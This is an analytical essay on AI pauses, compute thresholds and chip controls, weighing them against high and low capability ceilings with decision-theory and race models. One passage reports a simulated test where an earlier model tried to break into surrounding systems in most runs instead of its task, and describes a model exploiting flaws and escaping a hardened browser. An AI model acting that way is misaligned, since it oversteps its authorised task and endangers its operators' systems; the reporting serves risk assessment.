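# Do AI Pauses and Compute Controls Keep Their Value Whether or Not Superintelligence Is Reachable?

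## The three measures and the idea of an intelligence ceiling

Pauses, compute thresholds and chip controls are three ways to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or to decide who may carry it out. A pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems more capable than existing ones. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to whoever trains a system. Chip controls limit who can buy, make or use the specialised processors on which AI runs. People who argue for these measures often expect superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Others doubt that superintelligence is possible, or expect progress to level off around human ability. Governments and companies have to act before anybody knows who is right, so it matters whether a measure is worth having only if superintelligence is possible.

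### What each measure acts on

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts those numbers to improve its output. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference both use computation, or "compute", which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

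The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros. The RAND Forecasting Initiative was already quoting this figure in September 2025, in its question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours of work by H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia), used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. One H100 would have needed about 28,000 years, and 100,000 of them a little over three months. These estimates rest on rather vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch AI considers them significantly uncertain. It estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly a twenty-fourth as much compute. Training compute at the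 frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some company has probably passed the Grok 4 figure by now without publishing the number.

Inference, or running a trained model, uses compute differently from training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware, estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But so many people use these models at once that most AI compute goes to running them rather than training them.

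A pause stops training but not inference. Existing models keep working, and their users keep finding new uses for them. A pause can start on a fixed date or, as Ord (2026) mentions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, when systems reach set levels of capability. What counts as training is less obvious than it used to be. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the refinements after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good results), typically needed much less compute. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that these later stages have begun to match and overtake the main run. A pause that covered only the main run would miss a large and growing part of training.

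A compute threshold, by contrast, only identifies the training runs to which some duty applies, and that duty can range from notifying the government to an outright ban. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a small specialised model may be dangerous in a way that a large chatbot isn't. No publicly known model had crossed the higher threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Grok 4 later used about five times that much compute. Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can work out how much compute a run will use before it begins, whereas a model's abilities can be discovered only once it exists.

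Chip controls limit both training and inference, but only for the organisations denied chips. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. A company that has the chips can continue at full speed. Export controls therefore slow a rival, but they slow progress at the frontier only if that rival was driving it.

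### Why compute is the handle

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters because developers who train with more of it have reliably produced more capable general-purpose models. They also give four reasons to think a government can control it.

Compute is detectable: a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the buildings that house such machines need cooling plants, power lines and permits. It is also excludable, since whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one person's job can't run another's. By contrast, anyone can use an algorithm once it is published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, while research talent has no good unit of measurement. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese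 company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. When Sastry and colleagues graded the inputs to AI on these four properties, compute scored "high" on all of them, while data, algorithms and talent did not score "high" on any.

They also rated the finished model low on detectability, which is a large part of why they want rules on development as well as on use. Thieves can copy a model, or its maker can publish it, and then anyone with a modest number of chips can run it in secret.

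Each property has gaps, which the same paper lists. Someone could build a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. A satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what its owner computes there. The chip market is concentrated now, but that could change, perhaps faster if export controls give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

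The four properties are facts about hardware, so they hold whether or not superintelligence is possible. The link between compute and capability does depend on how far AI can improve. If AI can keep improving far past human level, the largest training runs will keep producing the most capable systems, and a rule that targets those runs will still cover them. If capabilities level off, extra compute adds less and less capability at the top, while more efficient algorithms let smaller developers reach the same level. A regulator could then infer much less about how dangerous a system is from the size of its training run.

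### What can look like a ceiling

An intelligence ceiling is the highest level of capability that AI can reach. Ord pictures it as a horizontal line on a graph of capability against time, which the curve approaches and never crosses. His simplest version is the equation for logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is capability, k is the growth rate at the start and K is the height of the ceiling. Dividing growth by A gives the proportional growth rate at any moment, k(1 − A/K). This rate is 99% of k when A is a hundredth of K, and still 90% of k when A is a tenth of K. A low K and a very high K therefore give almost the same curve for a long time, which makes it hard to estimate the ceiling from early data.

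There is also no agreed unit for measuring intelligence, so "halfway to the ceiling" has no definite meaning until a scale is chosen. Ord points out that progress in computer chess is linear in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but exponential in the odds of beating a given player.

At least three different things go by the name of a ceiling, and they have quite different consequences for policy.

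Physics and logic impose limits that no engineering will remove. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and some questions have no general procedure that answers them. Few people dispute these limits, but they disagree about how close humans are to them. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that we are nowhere near them, because the brain works under tight constraints on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory that a machine need not share. Toby Walsh had already argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that there is little reason to think the limits lie far above us. His example of a limit that emerges from complexity is Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a human can keep up. This is an odd example, because the number comes from a correlation between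 brain size and group size among primates, which suggests that a bigger brain would have a higher limit. Roman Yampolskiy writes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that the limits may be so remote that they never make a practical difference.

Carlsmith's point seems the stronger. It shows that AI could exceed the human brain in speed, size and memory, though not how much ability this would add. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind and so have a stake in the question, think that large collectives of AI systems, at least, are unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence.

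Progress can also stop because a method has reached its limit. The best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could achieve with the same compute, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Ord adds training data as another possible limit. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and code, and performance may level off in fields without such checks. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. They also expect researchers who reach a ceiling of this kind to look for a new approach. Finding one might take two years or fifty, and until then policymakers could not tell the plateau from a permanent one. A government that scrapped its controls because progress had stopped might need to restore them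 quickly.

AI could also keep getting more intelligent but benefit less and less from it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter imagines a world that consists only of chess, where a program close to perfect play would gain almost nothing from more thinking. Parts of the real world also limit what more intelligence can achieve. Genewein and colleagues point to experiments on living organisms, economies and the weather, which can't be rushed, and to factories, which have to be built. Yampolskiy notes that diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, since a logarithm grows ever more slowly but still passes every finite value. Returns also need not fall everywhere at once. A system designing drugs has to wait for trial results, while one attacking software can try something, see it fail and try again within seconds.

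For choosing between policies, it is useful to distinguish two outcomes. With a high ceiling, AI can go far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. With a low ceiling, capabilities level off at or not far above the best human performance, whatever the cause. A low ceiling has to hold for groups of systems as well as single ones. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Anyone who expects a low ceiling therefore needs to explain why numbers and speed wouldn't make up the difference. Possible explanations include the difficulty of coordinating so many systems and the slow pace of experiments.

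### The danger level

A policymaker needs to know both the ceiling on AI capability and the danger level, the capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe or enable someone else to cause one. There is probably no single danger level. The level for computer attacks may be far from the level for designing a pathogen, and both depend on how good the defences are. A society that patches its software faster, for example, raises the level for computer attacks. Still, comparing the danger level with the ceiling gives three cases.

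If the ceiling lies below the danger level, AI never becomes able to do catastrophic harm, so a pause delays useful products without preventing a disaster.

If the ceiling is low but above the danger level, AI becomes dangerous and then stops improving. The leading developers stall, the followers catch up, and abilities that only one company had spread to many. At least defenders no longer have to keep up with improving AI, and delay could help them a lot if they use the extra time.

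If the ceiling is high, the danger level is almost certainly below it, because a system better than every expert could at least help with whatever harm experts can do. Systems would also keep getting stronger, so delay helps only if people use the time for something that will still work on much stronger ones.

The middle case is easy to overlook because arguments about AI risk so often turn into arguments about whether superintelligence is possible. A recent example shows why it deserves attention. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or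 devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence includes Astra's work on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that work, Astra found and exploited two more flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

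None of this requires superintelligence. Skilled human teams also write exploits, though more slowly and at greater cost. If AI progress had stopped permanently on the day of the announcement, the ability would still exist, and other developers would eventually reproduce it.

How close Astra comes to the danger level is debatable. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the rating is OpenAI's own determination. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model two days later, but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Defenders can also use Astra's cyber skills to find and fix security holes. A model's disposition matters as well as its ability. In a simulated test without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs instead of doing its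 assigned task, while the more capable Astra never did. But a malicious user with a stolen or copied model as capable as Astra would be a serious problem wherever the intelligence ceiling lies.

### What "robust" means

A measure is robust here if it helps a lot under one ceiling and has few drawbacks under the other. It doesn't have to be the best choice in every case, which perhaps no measure could be. But doing well on average isn't enough, because a measure with a good average could still be disastrous under the ceiling that turns out to be real.

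Judging a pause, a threshold or a chip control by this standard requires knowing its benefits, its drawbacks and how long it lasts in each of the three cases. A duty to report large training runs is a small burden under any ceiling, but it achieves little unless somebody acts on the reports. A long pause might be worth almost any sacrifice if the ceiling is high, but bring almost no benefit to offset its drawbacks if the ceiling is below the danger level. Chip controls harm trade and diplomacy from the day they start, while their benefit depends on how soon the excluded country can make its own chips or manage with fewer.

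## Decision models: the option value of a pause and the cost of delay

A government can choose a policy on AI development before it knows where the intelligence ceiling lies. It can pause now, continue, or continue while preserving its ability to pause later. The value of the third choice depends on how much the government will learn in the meantime and whether it will still be able to act by then. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with more information, option value.

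### Where the idea comes from

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the basic argument in 1974, in a paper on whether to develop or preserve natural land. Building on a wild valley is irreversible, but a planner who leaves it alone can still build next year. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and named it the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average, and then picks the option with the highest value, will make irreversible choices too often.

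Suppose that developing the valley is worth 10, and preserving it is equally likely to be worth 18 or nothing, so 9 on average. A planner who has to choose now builds. But suppose a survey next year will show what preserving the valley is worth, and waiting a year loses almost none of the value of either choice. The planner can then wait, preserve the valley if that is worth 18, and otherwise build for 10. Waiting is worth 14 on average, even though preserving the valley permanently is worth less on average than building. This holds even if the planner isn't cautious, as long as they expect to learn something and can still act on it.

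Option value is a reason to choose whichever course leaves more choices open, and for AI it takes some work to find out which course that is. People who favour a pause often argue for waiting because a catastrophe can't be undone. But a government that lets training continue this year can still pause next year, unless that is too late, and a pause may itself be hard to undo.

### A worked example

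The numbers here are invented to show the reasoning. Let p, the probability of a high ceiling, be 0.2. (Actual estimates of p vary a great deal.) If the ceiling is high, an unrestrained course loses 100 units of whatever the government cares about. A pause removes 30 of that loss and costs 10, a net gain of 20. If the ceiling is low, and below the danger level, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so a pause costs 4 and gains nothing. Pausing now is worth

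0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.8

compared with carrying on. It breaks even at p = 1/6, so someone who puts the chance of a high ceiling at 15% should reject the pause and someone who puts it at 20% should accept it.

The government could instead pay 0.5 now to keep a later pause possible, perhaps by training inspectors and keeping a register of chips. It then waits to see where the ceiling lies and pauses only if the ceiling is high. Let s be the probability that this later pause comes in time and works. The option is worth

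0.2 × 20 × s − 0.5 = 4s − 0.5

which is 1.5 at s = 0.5, nearly twice the value of pausing now. Below s = 0.325 pausing now is better. Below s = 0.125 the government would do better to save its 0.5. More efficient algorithms are one of the things that lower s, because they let more developers train powerful systems without many chips.

This version favors waiting because it assumes that a later pause costs nothing if it fails and that the government never mistakes a low ceiling for a high one. If a failed pause still costs 10, the option at s = 0.5 is worth only 0.5, less than pausing now. If the government pauses by mistake in more than about 22% of low-ceiling cases, the option loses its advantage.

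The results change again if the low ceiling is above the danger level. If an unrestrained course under that ceiling loses 10 through stolen or misused models, and a pause again removes three-tenths of the loss, the pause saves 3 and costs 4. Pausing now is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, and it breaks even at p = 1/21, just under 5%. The pause still has a net loss of 1 under the low ceiling, but that is small enough for a small chance of a high ceiling to justify it. If the low-ceiling loss were above 13⅓, the pause would be worthwhile even for someone certain that superintelligence is impossible. The option is still worth 4s − 0.5, so it beats pausing at once only if s is above 0.925.

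### Choosing without a probability

All of this requires a value for p, and people who have thought hard about AI disagree enormously about it. The minimax regret rule doesn't require one. For each ceiling, a decision-maker finds the best available course and works out how much worse every other course does, which is that course's regret. They then choose the course whose largest regret across all the ceilings is smallest.

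The table again assumes a low ceiling, below the danger level. Its values are relative to continuing without restraint, and the option has s = 0.5.

| Course | High ceiling | Low ceiling | Average at p = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pause now | +20 | −4 | +0.8 | 4 |
| Pay for the option | +9.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 10.5 |

Pausing now has the lowest maximum regret, because it wastes at most 4. The option has the best average but comes second on regret, and it needs s above 0.825 to come first. Its regret of 10.5 also understates how much a government could regret the option, because that figure averages over the later pause working and failing. If a government took the option and the later pause failed, its regret would be 20.5, slightly more than if it had done nothing.

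The rule suits a decision-maker who will have to answer for the outcome and has no trustworthy odds. But its result doesn't depend on p, even when there is good evidence about p. With these payoffs, the result is a pause whether the chance of a high ceiling is one in two or one in a billion. Whoever fills in the table also has great influence over the result. If the assumed loss from superintelligence doubles to 200, and a pause still removes three-tenths of it at a cost of 10, the regret from not pausing rises from 20 to 50.

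### Halting training and restricting use

A pause on training can lose little once AI is close to a low ceiling, because existing models keep running and most of the remaining gains come from using them more widely in hospitals, offices and schools, and from people working out what to do with them. Restricting use would forgo those gains. If the measure in the example also restricted use, and this raised the loss under the low ceiling from 4 to 12, the measure would be worth −5.6, and p would have to exceed 0.375 to justify it.

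In practice, the line between the two is blurred. A hospital that wants a model adapted to its own records needs some training, which a badly drafted moratorium would forbid. Even if there is a ceiling on AI capability, a halt would delay the improvements still possible if today's systems are well below it.

A pause on training also stops many of the experiments that would reveal the ceiling, a drawback the example leaves out. The planner's survey of the valley goes ahead whether or not anybody builds, but the most direct way to find out whether AI levels off is to train larger systems. A government that pauses at p = 0.2 may face the same decision a year later, with p still at about 0.2 and the losses from the delay already incurred. Researchers can still test existing models and train small ones, and some of their findings will bear on the question. But early growth reveals little about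 the height of a ceiling, so small systems may not settle it.

Continuing without a pause has the opposite problem, because the training run that reveals a high ceiling may also produce the first system able to cause a catastrophe. Waiting for evidence is therefore worthwhile only if a clear sign of a high ceiling appears long enough before such a system to leave time to act. Much of the disagreement about s is about how long that interval would be.

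### Bostrom's timing model

The example assumed that a pause under a high ceiling costs 10. At p = 0.2, any cost above 14 would make pausing now a mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the cost of delay is very large. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people now die every day.

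He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they have 40 more years to live on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and the probability of catastrophe is x, launching is better when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

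A later launch may be safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant fraction g each year as safety research advances, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting t years gives an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

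The first term is life before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a delay of 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 3.9 years if it halves each year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best course is to launch immediately despite a 50% risk of extinction, because people would die of other causes faster than the technology became safe. The formula gives long delays only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly but not negligibly. At 80% risk and 1% progress a year, the delay is about 14 years.

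Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also shortens it, because the old and the sick have little time to wait.

Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in a short first phase, then 25%, then 5 or 10%, and finally 2%. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly and then delay full deployment for some months or a few years.

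In one version, nobody knows the initial risk, and tests give imperfect information about it. The best plan is then to launch if the tests keep going well and wait if they don't, rather than to set a date in advance. Waiting again has option value, but it comes at the end, when there is most to learn. By this reasoning, a pause today would come too early, but it would also be a mistake not to prepare for a later one.

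### Objections to the premises

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, answers Bostrom in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His main objection is that leaving out future people is a glaring moral omission when humanity's whole future is at risk. The omission greatly affects the result, because Bostrom's model treats extinction as a loss of 40 years for each living person and ignores everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right for someone who counts future generations and wants to make extinction less likely.

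Even for existing people, the criterion can approve a launch that very few people would accept on behalf of others. Bostrom notes that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. On that reading, the go-or-never test approves a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people if the other 4% go on to live 1,400 years, because that averages 56 years per person, more than the 40 they would have without the launch.

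Carlsmith also thinks the assumed death rate is too high. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which matches the roughly 40 years that people alive today have left on average, but only about 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Few people alive today will die in the next decade and many will die later, but the model spreads the deaths evenly, so it overstates how many would die during a short delay. With 0.75% in the formula, the 9.4-year delay becomes about 20 years. That is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but a more realistic rate would still lengthen the delay.

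Bostrom would accept some of this, since he calls the person-affecting view one perspective among several and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. His analysis is still the most careful account available of what people alive today would lose from a delay, and anyone who wants a pause of decades needs to answer it.

### If AI can't greatly extend life

The 1,400-year figure is the premise that depends most on AI's ceiling. For the choice between now and never, Bostrom considers a case where AI levels off near human ability and adds 20 years to the average remaining life instead of 1,360. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 33%. Putting m₁ = 1/60 into the timing formula shows how the best delay changes.

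| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if life expectancy becomes 1,400 years | Best delay if it becomes 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19.5 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 74 years |

Assumed life expectancy changes the loss from delay even more than it changes the dates. With a risk-free launch, a year's delay loses an average of 35 years of life per person, because 2.5% of people die while waiting and each would have gained 1,400 years. Everyone also lives one year in the meantime, so the net loss is 34 years per person. With a life expectancy of 60 years, the net loss is half a year (1.5 minus 1). Nearly all of the urgency in Bostrom's model therefore comes from the large gain in lifespan.

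The long delays in the last column hold only if the danger stays the same while the benefit shrinks, which may be the case if the low ceiling is above the level at which AI becomes dangerous. If the ceiling is below that level, the starting risk and the best delay are both zero, and each year of pause loses half a year of life per person without reducing risk. A low ceiling also leaves room for better lives, if not much longer ones. If AI doubled the quality of life without extending it, launching now would be better than never launching as long as the risk was under 50%. Near-human AI might also eventually extend life by more than 20 years by supplying large numbers of tireless researchers, though Bostrom expects clinical trials to keep early medical gains slow.

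### Building the brakes

Carlsmith argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that developers who move on before finishing that work may lose control of what they build. Anyone who accepts that this could happen but rejects any restraint has no plan for it. He therefore wants governments and companies to develop the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows that they must, which he calls "building the brakes". In the worked example, this corresponds to giving up the 0.5.

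Carlsmith also estimates when delay is worthwhile. Alongside the yearly death rate of 0.75%, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, destroys civilisation. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one cares mainly about civilisation or about the people now alive. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He rejects demands for something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because the other risks would continue in the meantime.

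This calculation assumes a high ceiling, because it counts on superintelligence to end the other dangers. Under a low ceiling, the ability to pause does little harm if nobody has to use it. It still has drawbacks, and Carlsmith acknowledges that international restraint tends to concentrate control over AI in one project or government and may give authoritarian states an advantage. He prefers standing rules that are applied anew at each level of capability to one long halt, and he wants them to allow safety research and harmless uses. Those exemptions would keep the low-ceiling cost nearer to 4 than to 12.

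### A pause that doesn't end

In 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett raised a different worry, that a pause might go on indefinitely. He argued that as AI grows more powerful, people will call for more and stricter regulation, so an indefinite halt, an absurd idea in 2023, could become a mainstream demand. He grants that such a halt would have real benefits, above all time for safety research and reflection. But to last, it would have to bind every country and keep up with improving technology, and the worldwide authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

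Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anybody intending it. When the launch date arrives, a decision-maker prefers to wait a little longer, and the same thing happens on each new date. This could happen even if everyone's preferences stay consistent over time. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each group has good reason to wait a few decades, and by then another such group has taken over.

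The lost experiments make this worse, because a pause is easiest to end when evidence shows that it is safe to resume or that there was never much to fear, and a ban on training cuts off part of that evidence. Under a low ceiling, the world might guard for decades against a system that nobody could build. Little would be lost by halting training at that point, but the surveillance would be as intrusive as under a high ceiling.

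Carlsmith doubts that a permanent ban is possible. Governments change, signatories leave, and nobody knows how to check reliably what researchers in another country are working on. This eases the worry about tyranny somewhat, but a ban too weak to last forever may also end before a long pause has lasted long enough. Setting a date on which a pause lapses unless governments renew it would reduce Barnett's risk, but it would lower s if they let the pause lapse too early.

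### Countries in a race

So far this section has assumed that a single government makes the decision. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students, once they understand the argument about extinction, ask why anybody is still building this technology. The usual answer is that if we don't, somebody else will. Two recent models that test this answer give opposite results.

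In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are accelerating AI development when option-value theories in finance suggest waiting. Under these theories, a firm should delay an irreversible investment when the outcome is very uncertain, and even rivals racing for the same patent may both hold back. In Tan's model, two states watch the value of AGI, V, which drifts and fluctuates at random, and each chooses when to deploy. The first to deploy takes the whole prize and the second gets practically nothing. Deployment requires an investment and carries a risk of ruin, which would impose a loss D on both states.

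D falls on both states whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a state compares the payoffs for going first and coming second. The state then weighs only the prize against the cost of the investment. So each state deploys as soon as V passes a "preemption threshold", even though deployment is worth its risks only above a higher "survival threshold". Tan calls the gap between them the suicide region. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a retitled version of the same paper, proves that the gap widens as D grows, because a worse catastrophe raises the survival threshold but not the preemption threshold. Tan concludes that smaller disasters along the way won't stop the race. Waiting regains its value if the state that comes second keeps something worth having, or if each state bears more of the damage it causes.

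Roussel, Lauwaert, Swoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that everybody suffers if one state loses control of superintelligence. They summarise their result in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. In their model, the cost of losing control can exceed the value of a safe victory. Once that cost is large enough relative to that value, racing has a negative expected payoff, and a purely selfish state does better under a moratorium. They claim that the perceived cost is rising, but not that governments have reached this point. They concede that mistrust and verification problems could prevent a moratorium that both sides would prefer.

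A shared catastrophe can be irrelevant in one model and decisive in the other because the models differ in what happens if a state holds back. In another invented example, the prize is 100, the investment is 10, and there is a 20% chance of a ruin that costs each state 1,000 if anyone races. When both race, each has half a chance at the prize and expects 40 − 200 − 10 = −170. A state that stays out while the other races expects −200. Racing is therefore the better reply to a racing rival, and, as Tan says, raising the cost of ruin, D, doesn't change that. But if the rival holds back, racing alone brings 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and holding back brings zero, so D decides the choice. Tan's cancellation works only when a state faces the same risk of ruin whether or not it races.

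Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but are each tempted by a hare if they expect the others to leave. Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both of you go slowly. You should race if you expect your rival to race, and otherwise you probably shouldn't. Governments' expectations of each other can therefore be self-fulfilling. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless and wouldn't want an agreement.

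Both models depend on a high ceiling for AI capabilities. In Tan's model, the state that finishes second gets nothing because the winner's AGI improves itself and dominates every field from then on. If capabilities level off near human ability, the follower catches up and keeps a good part of the value, which is one of the conditions under which Tan finds waiting worthwhile. The Leuven argument is also much weaker, because an AI no better than the best humans is much less likely to escape everybody's control for good. With less to gain from winning and less to fear from a disaster, states have less reason to race but also less selfish reason to agree to a halt. If the low ceiling is still above the danger level, the problem is more like ordinary arms control, because misused AI can do serious harm across borders but neither side expects to win or lose everything.

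Governments act on what they believe about the ceiling, though, and may keep racing towards a prize that doesn't exist. Suppose that in the invented race both the prize and the ruin exist only under a high ceiling, to which each state assigns probability p, while the investment of 10 is lost either way. Against a racing rival, joining in then brings an expected gain of 40p, which is less than the investment when p is below 0.25, so the state does better to stay out. Doubt about superintelligence therefore weakens the best-known argument against a pause as well as the case for one.

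## Trends, surveys and arguments on whether capabilities will level off

In the invented example, pausing was worthwhile once the chance of a high ceiling exceeded one in six. Nobody can measure that chance directly, but test scores show whether AI has stopped improving, surveys show what informed people expect, and there are serious arguments about how far AI could surpass the best humans.

### The capability trend

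Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. It therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The index has no maximum.

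In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. The trend line gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new record is at the top of the range expected from a steady trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) fairly call it "just one data point" in *The Epoch Brief*, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

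How much warning would an approaching ceiling give? When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. Suppose, then, that 5 points are one doubling of some underlying capability A, and that A follows the logistic curve towards a ceiling K. If the index would gain 14 points a year with no ceiling in sight, it gains

14 × (1 − A/K)

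points a year as the ceiling gets closer. With the ceiling 20 points above the best current model, K is 16 times A, and the index still rises by 13.1 points a year. The ordinary scatter in the scores would hide the difference, even though the ceiling is less than a year and a half of normal progress away. At a distance of 10 points the rate is 10.5, which might take a year of new models to confirm. Real plateaus may arrive more gradually or more abruptly than this curve, but the trend can't exclude one that begins in 2028. It does exclude one that AI has already reached.

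The index also has no reference score for the best humans, so even someone who knew the ceiling in ECI points couldn't tell whether it was high or low relative to them.

Scores on individual tests have risen very fast. ARC-AGI-3 drops an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and at its launch in March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Scores have also risen sharply on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable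 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026 and 88% for Fable 5, and OpenAI claims 98% for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra*.

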